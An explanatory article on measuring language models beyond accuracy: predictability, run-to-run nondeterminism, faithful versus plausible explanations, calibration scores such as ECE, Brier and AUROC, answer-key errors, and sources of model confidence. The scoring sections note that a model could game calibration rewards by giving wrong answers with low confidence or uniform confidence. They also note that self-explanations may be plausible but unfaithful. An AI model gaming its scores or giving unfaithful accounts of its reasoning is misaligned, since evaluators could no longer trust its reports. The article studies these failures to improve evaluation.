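# Measuring calibration, consistency and explainability in language models

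## What accuracy leaves out

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, such as an answer, a summary or code. Researchers commonly judge one with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. They give the model each item, mark the output right or wrong, and report the share of right outputs as the model's accuracy. A model that gets 400 of 500 items right has an accuracy of 80%.

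That figure describes only those 500 items. *New Report* (2026), statistical guidance from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed set, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of similar questions. Readers usually care about generalized accuracy, which is less certain because a benchmark contains only a sample of that population. But even a perfect estimate of it would give only the rate of success. Someone relying on a model also wants to know which answers to doubt, whether the same question will get the same answer tomorrow, and how far to trust the reasons given for an answer, and two models with the same accuracy can differ in all three.

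### Two systems with the same score

Suppose an office must approve or reject 1,000 expense claims and can choose between two systems that each decide 800 of them correctly. System A gets all 200 foreign-currency claims wrong and the rest right. System B also makes 200 errors, but nothing about a claim shows in advance whether the system will get it wrong.

Only System A lets the office divide the work between machine and clerk in advance. The office sends the foreign claims to the clerk, and if the clerk makes no mistakes, 200 checks remove every error. With System B, a clerk who has time for 200 checks must pick claims at random and will find about 40 of the errors. The other 160 stay among the 800 unchecked claims, so 20% of the machine's share is still wrong. Getting down to 50 errors takes 750 checks. Removing every error takes 1,000, so the system saves the office no work.

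Researchers at Princeton drew this contrast in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026): a fixed, identifiable set of failures "permits targeted mitigation", and failures that move about from run to run do not. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, go further and accept a lower average in exchange. They imagine one self-driving system that always detects pedestrians by day but often fails at night, and a rival with a better overall record whose failures come at random. They judge the daytime system safer, because a human can take over after dark. (The verdict does depend on somebody actually taking over.)

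Most systems will fall somewhere between fully predictable and completely unpredictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this range with six imaginary driving systems, each successful 62.5% of the time, on roads that vary in how winding and foggy they are. For two systems, one of these features is enough to predict success quite well, while two others require both. For the last two, any pattern is complicated, if there is one at all.

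### Why the same question can get different answers

The owner of System B might still hope to catch its errors by asking every question twice. Language models do often give different answers to the same question, because they generate text through a series of random draws. A model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model then uses the text so far, including the new token, to compute the next step, so a single different draw can change everything after it. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) examines this effect in AI agents, systems in which a model takes actions through software tools as well as writing. Given the same customer message, a support agent may ask a clarifying question on one run and recommend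 passing the case to a human on another.

A setting called temperature controls how readily the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most likely token, so the same request should always produce the same output, but often it doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that one model, sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The outputs differed because the load on the server varied. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly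 different sum. With routines that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 completions were identical, though in a separate speed test the fixed-order version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

So running a system twice can help find its errors. If every answer from System B had an independent 20% chance of error, two runs would disagree on about 320 of the 1,000 claims and would both be wrong on about 40. A clerk who checked the 320 would miss about 40 errors, compared with about 136 if the clerk checked 320 claims at random. However, the office would have to run the system twice on all 1,000 claims to know which ones to check.

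Actual errors seem to be less independent than that. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, poses each question with two different sets of documents. A version of Google's Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get a question wrong with the second set if it had got it wrong with the first than if it had got it right. For other models the ratio ranged from 3.0 to 6.8, where 1 would mean independent errors. These ratios show that errors cluster on the same questions, and when a model also repeats the same wrong answer, a second run won't reveal the error. The researchers conclude that most errors come from settled false beliefs and few from chance, but the ratio alone doesn't establish that. A model with no settled false beliefs would have a ratio of 9 if it had an even chance of being right on each attempt at the hardest fifth of the questions and always got the rest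 right.

An accuracy score combines errors that recur on the same questions with errors that vary between attempts. NIST gives an example from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, where a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, one using word problems about small tables and the other asking whether arguments are logically valid. Results on the table task varied less between attempts at the same question, and more between questions, than results on the logic task. The table task was therefore closer to System A, at least in that its errors tended to recur on the same questions.

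Even when a model consistently fails on the same inputs, users may not be able to recognise them. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) ran models on every possible input to a set of question templates and found that failures were concentrated on a small number of inputs. Users could avoid those inputs more easily if they knew what the inputs had in common. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis (2026) built a procedure that proposes groups of items with raised error rates and then checks each group on fresh items. It confirmed five related patterns in an artificial lookup task, but none on samples from two public benchmarks. Repantis tested only a chosen set of item properties, so others might have done better, but users cannot assume that the inputs a model fails on will share an easily recognised property, such as a foreign currency.

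### Four things "predictable" can mean

Predictability, which System A seems to have and System B seems to lack, covers at least four properties, and a model can have some of them without the others.

One way a model can be predictable is for its confidence to indicate when it is likely to fail. Confidence is the model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of its chance of being right on an item. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is separate from discrimination, which is how well the confidence estimates sort right answers from wrong ones. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it, with hidden reasoning switched off so that they could not solve the task first. Every model overestimated its success. Most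 still separated the tasks they could do from those they could not better than chance, so a user could have relied on the ranking of tasks more than on the estimates. When confidence is informative enough, a model can also use it to abstain, declining to answer where it would otherwise guess. Broad evaluations such as the HELM benchmark and the agent study by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), measure calibration alongside other properties.

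A model can also be predictable by being consistent, which means that its outputs agree when someone repeats the input, rewords it, or asks a logically related question. A consistent model is not necessarily correct, since it can give the same wrong answer every time.

A person outside the model can also forecast whether it will succeed, and so can an assessor, a separate program that estimates the model's chance of success on an item before the model answers. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines its subject as forecasting outcomes such as performance and safety, which does not require forecasting the model's full behaviour. For example, a company that orders a marketing speech from a model wants the text to surprise it, but would like to know beforehand whether the speech will persuade and whether it will offend.

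People seem to be poor at this kind of forecast. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a test in which people did only marginally better than guessing at predicting the success of GPT-4, a model from 2023. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests that this is because current models lack some of the abilities behind human performance, such as monitoring one's own thinking, so people are misled by their intuitions about how skill at one task carries over to another. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) adds that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use productively if its users cannot tell where it is reliable.

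Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, show that a model can be at least as good as another on every question and still have a higher error rate in use. One model might do only arithmetic, while another does arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who sees the second model handle hard calculus may reasonably trust it with all three subjects, while the first model's limits are obvious, so its user asks it only arithmetic. With 100 questions in each subject, the first model answers 100 and gets them all right. The second answers 300 and gets 100 wrong. Its error rate is worse, as Vafa and colleagues point out, but it also gives 100 more right answers. Whether its user is worse off depends on whether a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

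Finally, an observer may be able to forecast a model's answers, whether right or wrong. Explanations matter most here, because someone who has read a model's reasons for one answer might be able to predict its answer when the question changes. The evidence is mixed. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people forecast GPT-4's answers to altered questions. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports better results with language models as observers. Explanations improved the forecasts for every model studied, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

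A system can have some of these properties without the others, as a third system for the expense office shows. System C approves every claim. If 800 of the 1,000 claims are in order, it too is 80% accurate. It reports 80% confidence in every decision, so it is perfectly calibrated. It never contradicts itself, and anyone who has watched it briefly can predict its next answer. But its confidence is the same for valid and invalid claims, and nobody can predict whether it will be right about a claim without first judging that claim, which is the work the office wanted to hand over.

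### Faithful and plausible explanations

Interpretability here means the extent to which people can understand and use a model's outputs and the explanations that accompany them. It differs from mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers a network's internal representations and computations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as accessible mainly to people with advanced expertise.

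Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of an explanation that are easy to confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. Suppose System A rejects a valid claim because it has read yen as dollars. "The amount exceeds the travel limit" is a plausible explanation, and a busy clerk will probably accept it. A faithful explanation would mention the currency. It would make the system look worse but be far more useful, because the clerk would know which other claims to recheck. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may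 be the worst case in that situation.

Asking people to rate explanations does not show whether the explanations are faithful to the model's reasoning or only plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that raters who already understood how the model reached its output would not need the explanation, so their ratings can only measure plausibility. Testing whether users do better work with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that is supposed to highlight the words behind each output, but instead highlights random meaningful words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

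Language models make the problem more acute because they write their own fluent explanations on request. Herrewijnen and colleagues call these self-explanations highly plausible and "questionably faithful". They argue that a model produces the explanation by the same process as the answer, with no access to information about how that process ran. This is a reason to doubt self-explanations but does not prove them unfaithful, since an explanation can be accurate even if the model did not inspect its own process. The gains in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* suggest that self-explanations carry at least some information about how a model decides.

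Researchers cannot observe the reasoning process directly and compare the explanation with it, so they rely on proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions, which leaves faithfulness "an open validation problem". Jacovi and Goldberg had already advised against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so the two will diverge on some input, and a critic who looks long enough will find it. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose. For example, a method might be faithful enough for sorting film reviews but not for answering questions.

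## Scoring the match between confidence and correctness

Scoring a model's confidence requires two numbers for each answer, the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong). The three most common scores, ECE, the Brier score and AUROC, give different weight to calibration and discrimination, so they can rank two models differently.

For example, a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of those (75%) are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 20 of those (50%) are right. Its overall accuracy is 65%, and it is overconfident in both groups because its confidence is higher than its accuracy.

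### Three scores for the same answers

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in each:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|a_b - c_b|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ the number in bin $b$, $a_b$ the share of those that are right and $c_b$ their mean confidence. The bins usually have equal width. Princeton University's *Methodology*, which lists the formulas behind a test of AI agents, uses ten bins. In the example the gaps are 0.15 and 0.10, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13.

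The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence $c_i$ and outcome $y_i$:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 45 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 20 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36 = 23, and dividing by the 100 answers gives a score of 0.230. The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by "hedging", or forecasting something other than what they expected. Brier's version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2, twice the modern scale for yes-or-no outcomes.

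AUROC measures only discrimination. It takes every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer and counts how often the right one has the higher confidence:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tied pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

With 65 right answers and 35 wrong ones, there are 2,275 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 900 of them, the right answer has a confidence of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6. In 300, the wrong answer has the higher confidence. The other 1,075 are ties, which count as half, so AUROC is (900 + 537.5) / 2,275, or about 0.63. Halving every confidence would leave AUROC unchanged because only the order matters. As Pacchiardi and colleagues point out, a badly calibrated predictor can therefore have a high AUROC.

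Now suppose the model gave every answer a confidence of 0.65. All 100 answers would fall into one bin with an accuracy of 0.65, so ECE would be 0. The Brier score would be 0.65 × 0.35² + 0.35 × 0.65² = 0.2275, slightly better than before. AUROC would be 0.5, because every pair would be tied. Using the same confidence for every answer therefore improves ECE and the Brier score, but it doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

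*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) both warn that a constant confidence can achieve a low ECE, and both report all three scores. Forecasters knew of this problem long before language models. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that calibrated forecasts are easy to produce if they need not carry information. The constant's win on the Brier score is more surprising, because that score rewards information.

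### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a score to a stated probability once the outcome is known. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The rule is strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a worse expected score.

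The Brier score is strictly proper. Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model gives it confidence $c$. The squared error will be $(1-c)^2$ with probability $p$ and $c^2$ with probability $1-p$, so its expected value is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The term $p(1-p)$ does not depend on the stated confidence, and $(c-p)^2$ is zero only when $c = p$. If the true chance is 0.75, a confidence of 0.75 has an expected score of 0.1875. Raising the confidence to 0.9 worsens the score to 0.21, and raising it to 1 worsens the score to 0.25.

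The squaring is essential because it makes reporting one's true confidence the best strategy. Suppose a forecaster thinks an answer has a 0.75 chance of being right. If the penalty were the plain distance between confidence and outcome, reporting 0.75 would give an expected penalty of 0.375, while claiming certainty would give only 0.25. Forecasters would do best to claim certainty whenever they thought an answer more likely right than wrong.

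ECE scores a whole set of answers rather than each one separately, but the same test applies, which is whether the true probabilities give the best expected score. Take two answers with true chances of 0.4 and 0.6 of being correct. If the model gives exactly those confidences, each answer is alone in its bin, where the accuracy can only be 0 or 1, and the expected ECE is 0.48. If the model gives both answers 0.5, they share a bin. ECE is then 0 if exactly one answer is right, which has probability 0.52, and 0.5 otherwise. The expected ECE is 0.24, so the model halves it by hiding the difference between the answers. The expected Brier score is better with the true probabilities, at 0.24 against 0.25.

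ECE can rate a truthful forecaster worse than an uninformative one even when there are many items. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) considers any number of items whose true probabilities are spread between 1/3 and 2/3. If ECE groups only identical confidences, a forecaster who states the exact probabilities gets an ECE of at least 1/3, however many items there are, because almost no two probabilities are the same. A forecaster who always says 0.5 gets an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows. Wider bins reduce the truthful forecaster's disadvantage, but even with unlimited data in every bin, the two would only tie at zero.

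Hartline and colleagues also prove that replacing every confidence with the average confidence never makes ECE worse. In the 100-answer example, the average confidence is 0.78, and using it for every answer leaves ECE at 0.13. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) describes another trick, for forecasters who make predictions one after another. Suppose 54 of 100 events forecast at 50% have happened. The forecaster can also give 50% to the next eight events that are certain not to happen, which brings the rate to 54 out of 108 and the error to zero.

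Hartline and colleagues' remedy is a measure with only two bins, separated by a randomly chosen boundary. It sums confidence minus outcome in each bin, adds the squares of the two sums, and divides by the square of the number of answers. The final score is the average of this result over all possible boundaries. In the two-answer case, the true probabilities and the constant 0.5 have the same expected error, 0.12, so reporting the constant no longer gives an advantage. When the items are a random sample, only the true probabilities minimise the expected error.

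The Brier score cannot replace a calibration measure, because even perfectly calibrated confidences score above zero unless they are all 0 or 1. Its guarantee also covers only the confidence, not the answer, so a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a perfect score. Finlay and colleagues point out that a model trained on calibration alone could get a high reward by giving wrong answers with low confidence, so they also reward correct answers.

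### Splitting the Brier score

The constant's win on the Brier score makes sense once the score is split into parts. Consider a group of answers that share a confidence $c_g$, and let $a_g$ be the share that are right. The algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper also gives the group's mean squared error, which is $(c_g-a_g)^2 + a_g(1-a_g)$. Now let $w_g$ be the group's share of all answers and $q$ the overall accuracy. Averaged over groups, $a_g(1-a_g)$ equals $q(1-q)$ minus the variance of the groups' accuracies. So

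$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_g w_g (c_g-a_g)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_g w_g (a_g-q)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{q(1-q)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is a squared version of the calibration gap, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how much the groups' accuracies differ from the overall accuracy, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right.

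In the example, reliability is 0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.10² = 0.0175, resolution is 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.015, and uncertainty is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Together they give 0.0175 − 0.015 + 0.2275 = 0.230, as before. The constant has zero for both reliability and resolution. It scores better than the model because the model's overconfidence adds more to its score (0.0175) than separating its better answers from its worse ones subtracts (0.015).

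A user can easily repair the loss by reading every 0.9 as 0.75 and every 0.6 as 0.5, which reduces the reliability term to zero and leaves the resolution unchanged.

| Confidences | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as given | 0.13 | 0.230 | 0.63 |
| 0.65 for every answer | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 and 0.5, after correction | 0 | 0.2125 | 0.63 |

Such relabelling cannot help the constant, which gives every answer the same confidence. Zhu and Ebert state the general rule for weather forecasts: statistical correction can always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. A user with enough past results to make the correction should therefore prefer the overconfident model in the example, even though the constant does better on two of the three scores.

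The table makes the corrected model look somewhat better than it is, because the 0.75 and the 0.5 come from the same 100 answers used to score it. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that splitting the score on a sample overestimates what recalibration could achieve. The split also requires answers that share a confidence value. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, notes that if every confidence is different, resolution and uncertainty cancel and reliability equals the whole score. Analysts can group nearby values, but then the three terms no longer add up exactly to the score.

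### Bins and small samples

ECE depends on where the evaluator draws the bins. Suppose 33 of the 40 less confident answers in the example had been right instead of 20. The model would then be overconfident at 0.9, where 75% are right, and underconfident at 0.6, where 82.5% are right. With ten bins, ECE is 0.18. With two bins split at 0.5, all 100 answers fall in the upper bin, where the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.78, so ECE is 0.

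A tiny change in confidence can also move an answer into another bin. Two answers at 0.50, one right and one wrong, have an ECE of 0. If the wrong one drops to 0.49 and a boundary lies at 0.50, ECE jumps to 0.495.

Using more bins prevents errors from cancelling but leaves fewer answers in each bin, so chance alone produces gaps. Suppose a bin holds ten answers, each with a confidence of 0.8 and a true 80% chance of being right. The number right will often be seven or nine, and the average gap is about 0.10. With 1,000 answers in the bin, it is about 0.01. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so these chance gaps add up. Even if the model in the main example had a true 90% chance of being right on the 60 answers and a 60% chance on the 40, its expected ECE would be about 0.04.

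Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulation. They generated results from a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences followed those of a real image classifier, drew samples of 200, and computed ECE with the usual 15 equal-width bins. Across a million repetitions, the scores were systematically well above the true value of zero. The bias was most severe for perfectly calibrated models, so ECE can understate the difference between a well-calibrated model and a poorly calibrated one. The bias also makes ECEs from tests of different sizes hard to compare, since the same model tends to have a lower ECE on a larger test.

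Several repairs keep the basic idea of ECE:

- **Bins with equal numbers of answers**, often called adaptive bins, avoid nearly empty ones. Roelofs and colleagues found that they gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width. Their drawback, as Lane notes, is that some bins become very wide and hide variation inside them.
- **Debiased estimates** subtract the error that chance alone would produce. In tests by *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), such an estimate came closer to the truth than ordinary ECE, especially with many bins or few samples.
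- **The sweep method**, which Roelofs and colleagues propose, adds equal-sized bins one at a time and stops before accuracy ceases to rise from each bin to the next. It assumes that higher confidence really does go with higher accuracy.
- **Smoothed measures** fit a continuous curve of accuracy against confidence. They avoid sudden jumps at bin boundaries, but many require a choice of how much to smooth, which takes the place of the choice of bins.

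Roelofs and colleagues found that the debiased estimate was better for perfectly calibrated models and the sweep method was better for miscalibrated ones. The choice of measure can change which recalibration method looks best. For each of ten image classifiers, they used each measure to pick the best of three recalibration methods and compared the pick with that of a more careful estimate. The picks matched in three cases with ordinary ECE and in seven with the sweep method.

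None of this removes the advantage of stating a constant confidence, and Hartline and colleagues prove that the smoothed measures in use before theirs also favour it. An evaluator can still check whether an ECE is larger than chance would explain by simulating outcomes from the stated confidences many times and computing the ECE of each simulation. In the main example, fewer than one simulation in a hundred would reach an ECE of 0.13, so the overconfidence is very unlikely to be due to chance.

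Another fault of ECE, however the bins are chosen, is that it measures differences rather than ratios. Lane notes that this hides large relative errors in small probabilities. If a model gives its answers a confidence of 0.999 and is right 99% of the time, it makes ten times as many mistakes as its confidence implies, but its ECE is only 0.009. The gap also adds very little to the Brier score. For a task where every error is serious, the ratio of actual to expected errors would be more informative.

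### Comparing models with different accuracy

The Brier score doesn't require choosing bins, but it depends heavily on accuracy. A model whose confidence is always equal to its accuracy $q$ has a Brier score of $q(1-q)$, which is 0.2275 at 65% accuracy and 0.0475 at 95%. Lower scores are better, so the 95% accurate model would score far better than the corrected model in the table, even though only the corrected model's confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Princeton test's main measure of predictability is one minus the Brier score, which would be 0.9525 for the model with uninformative confidence.

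Winkler (1994), in *Evaluating Probabilities*, developed scoring rules that allow fairer comparison between such cases. In the version that Pacchiardi and colleagues use, each answer's score is the improvement in squared error over the constant $q$, divided by a scaling factor:

$$W_i = \frac{(q-y_i)^2 - (c_i-y_i)^2}{D_i}$$

The factor $D_i$ is $(1-q)^2$ if the confidence is above $q$, and $q^2$ otherwise. The final score is the average over all answers. Whatever the accuracy, giving confidence 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every incorrect one scores 1, and giving confidence $q$ to every answer scores 0. In the example, the original confidences score −0.05 and the corrected ones score 0.07.

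A simpler adjustment divides the overall improvement in the Brier score by $q(1-q)$. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios are generally not proper even when the underlying score is, although for the Brier score the incentive to misstate confidence shrinks as the number of forecasts grows. Winkler's rule remains strictly proper if $q$ is fixed in advance, but only approximately so if $q$ is the accuracy on the same test.

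Winkler's score can be unstable for very accurate models. At 95% accuracy, a right answer given with 0.99 confidence scores 0.96, while a wrong one scores about −31. One confident error therefore cancels about 32 equally confident right answers, so a few such errors can determine the result. AUROC can also be used to compare models, because its values for perfect and random ranking do not depend on accuracy. But it too becomes unstable when there are few wrong answers to pair with right ones.

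### When the answer key is wrong

All these scores assume that the test's answer key is correct. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.95 and 95 are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the key is wrong for five of those 95, the model looks overconfident because its measured accuracy falls to 90%. Its ECE rises from 0 to 0.05 and its Brier score from 0.0475 to 0.0925.

The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, is even more sensitive to labeling errors. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the recorded outcome. If a model gives a correct answer with a confidence of 1 and the answer key marks it as wrong, that single error makes the average penalty infinite. Lane warns that this could cause serious trouble in data with mistaken labels.

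Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, measured the effect of such mistakes on 100 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They inspected every answer that automatic marking had scored as wrong. Some were correct variants, such as "Hazell" where the key had "James Hazell". In another case, the key gave the tennis player Jimmy Connors ten Grand Slam titles, but the model's answer of eight was correct. They also dropped one disputed question, on the origin of French fries. These changes removed about a third of the apparent errors (five of 14 for DeepSeek Flash and four of 12 for Claude Sonnet 5). Measured accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 91.9% for Sonnet, and the models' apparent calibration improved substantially. They checked only answers marked wrong, so they could not find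 any that had been wrongly marked right.

The better the model, the more a faulty answer key distorts the result. Suppose a model with 99% confidence is right 99% of the time, but the key wrongly rejects 3% of its right answers. About 4% of its answers will then count as errors, four times the true rate.

Evaluators can correct for a faulty key without finding each mistake if they know how common the mistakes are. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) assumes that a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels are wrong and that each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other $k-1$ options. An answer then counts as right if it is right and the label is sound, or if it is wrong and happens to match a wrong label. With true accuracy $A$, the measured accuracy is

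$$\tilde{A} = A(1-\epsilon) + (1-A)\frac{\epsilon}{k-1}$$

On a four-option test with 6% wrong labels, a true accuracy of 95% would appear as 89.4%. The evaluator can solve the equation for $A$ in each bin to recover the true accuracy, then compute ECE from the corrected figures.

The assumption that labeling mistakes fall at random is doubtful for language-model benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that many wrong labels come from the way a benchmark was built, such as rules that reward an answer for its format. Others were copied from older tests, such as the mathematics set GSM8K. Some questions have no single best answer. If such mistakes are concentrated among questions that models answer with high confidence, adjusting every confidence bin by the test's average error rate will correct the high-confidence bins too little and the others too much.

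## How a model's confidence is obtained, and how good it is

Researchers obtain the confidence figures used in the previous section's scores in four main ways: from the probabilities of the output tokens, from a number the model states, from agreement among repeated answers, and from a probe that reads the network's internal state. These methods can give very different figures for the same answer, and each needs a different degree of access to the model.

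### Probabilities of the output tokens

Confidence based on token probabilities takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates those probabilities anyway. On a multiple-choice question, the evaluator reads the probabilities of the answer letters and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose A has 0.60, B has 0.20, C and D have 0.05 each, and the other 0.10 is on tokens that are not answers. The confidence in A is then 0.60/0.90, or about 0.67. For a free-text answer, the evaluator combines the probabilities of all its tokens, for example by multiplying them.

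In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also tried a variant called P(True), in which they showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and clearly less well calibrated after it. Both findings concern models that are long out of date.

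The method's weakness is that it measures how likely a piece of text is, rather than how likely it is to be true. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra" with probability 0.5, "It's Canberra" with 0.3 and "The capital is Canberra" with 0.15. The probabilities for Canberra add up to 0.95, but no single phrasing has a probability above 0.5.

Written reasoning causes the opposite error. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that once a model's chain of thought contains "therefore the answer should be: C", the model gives C a very high probability, however weak the reasoning was. Companies also need not release these probabilities, and Michael and colleagues could get no usable ones for DeepSeek's models or OpenAI's o3.

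### A number the model states

The simplest alternative is to ask the model for a percentage along with its answer. This works with any model and needs only one response.

A model generates its stated confidence as text, and the numbers have some patterns also seen in people's estimates. Michael and colleagues found that 91.4% of the confidences stated by ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Fewer than 1% of token probabilities were multiples of 5%. Stated confidences also bunch near the top of the scale. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three open models on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the confidences bunched near the top even when the answers were wrong.

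For the three models where Michael and colleagues had both figures, stated confidence was about as well calibrated as token probability and often slightly better. But the comparison favours stated confidence because the models reasoned in writing first.

### Agreement among sampled answers

An evaluator can also ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Counting identical strings would treat "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" as different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by measuring disagreement between meanings. Their method has three steps:

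1. Sample several answers to the question, say ten, with the random draws switched on.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which a separate language model judges. "Born in Paris" entails "born in France" but not the reverse, so those two stay apart. The procedure in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) saves work by comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.
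3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out they are. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

If six of the ten answers mean Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne, the entropy is about 1.30. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 3.32 if all ten differed. This version needs only the text of the answers. Another version, which *OpenHalDet* (2026) uses to compare error detectors, weights each answer by its probability, so it also needs the token probabilities.

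Semantic entropy can't be used directly as a confidence because it can exceed 1 and describes the question rather than a particular answer. The value of 1.30, for example, applies equally to Canberra and to Melbourne. Evaluators can use it to rank answers and compute AUROC, but they need past results to convert it into a probability before they can compute ECE or a Brier score. The share of answers that agree (0.6 for Canberra) already lies between 0 and 1, though it may be badly calibrated.

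*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of language models in medicine, reports that semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than token-level confidence. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that it detects "confabulations", wrong answers that are arbitrary. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy is 0 and the answer appears reliable. The clustering of errors in the mortgage test described earlier suggests that such cases are common. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), which proposes a rival method, adds that small changes to a model can shift the probabilities on which the entropy depends. Generating ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, even before their meanings are compared.

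### Probes of the internal state

A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small, separate predictor that takes these numbers and estimates whether the model will be right. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. To set the weights, researchers need activations from many questions where they know whether the model was right.

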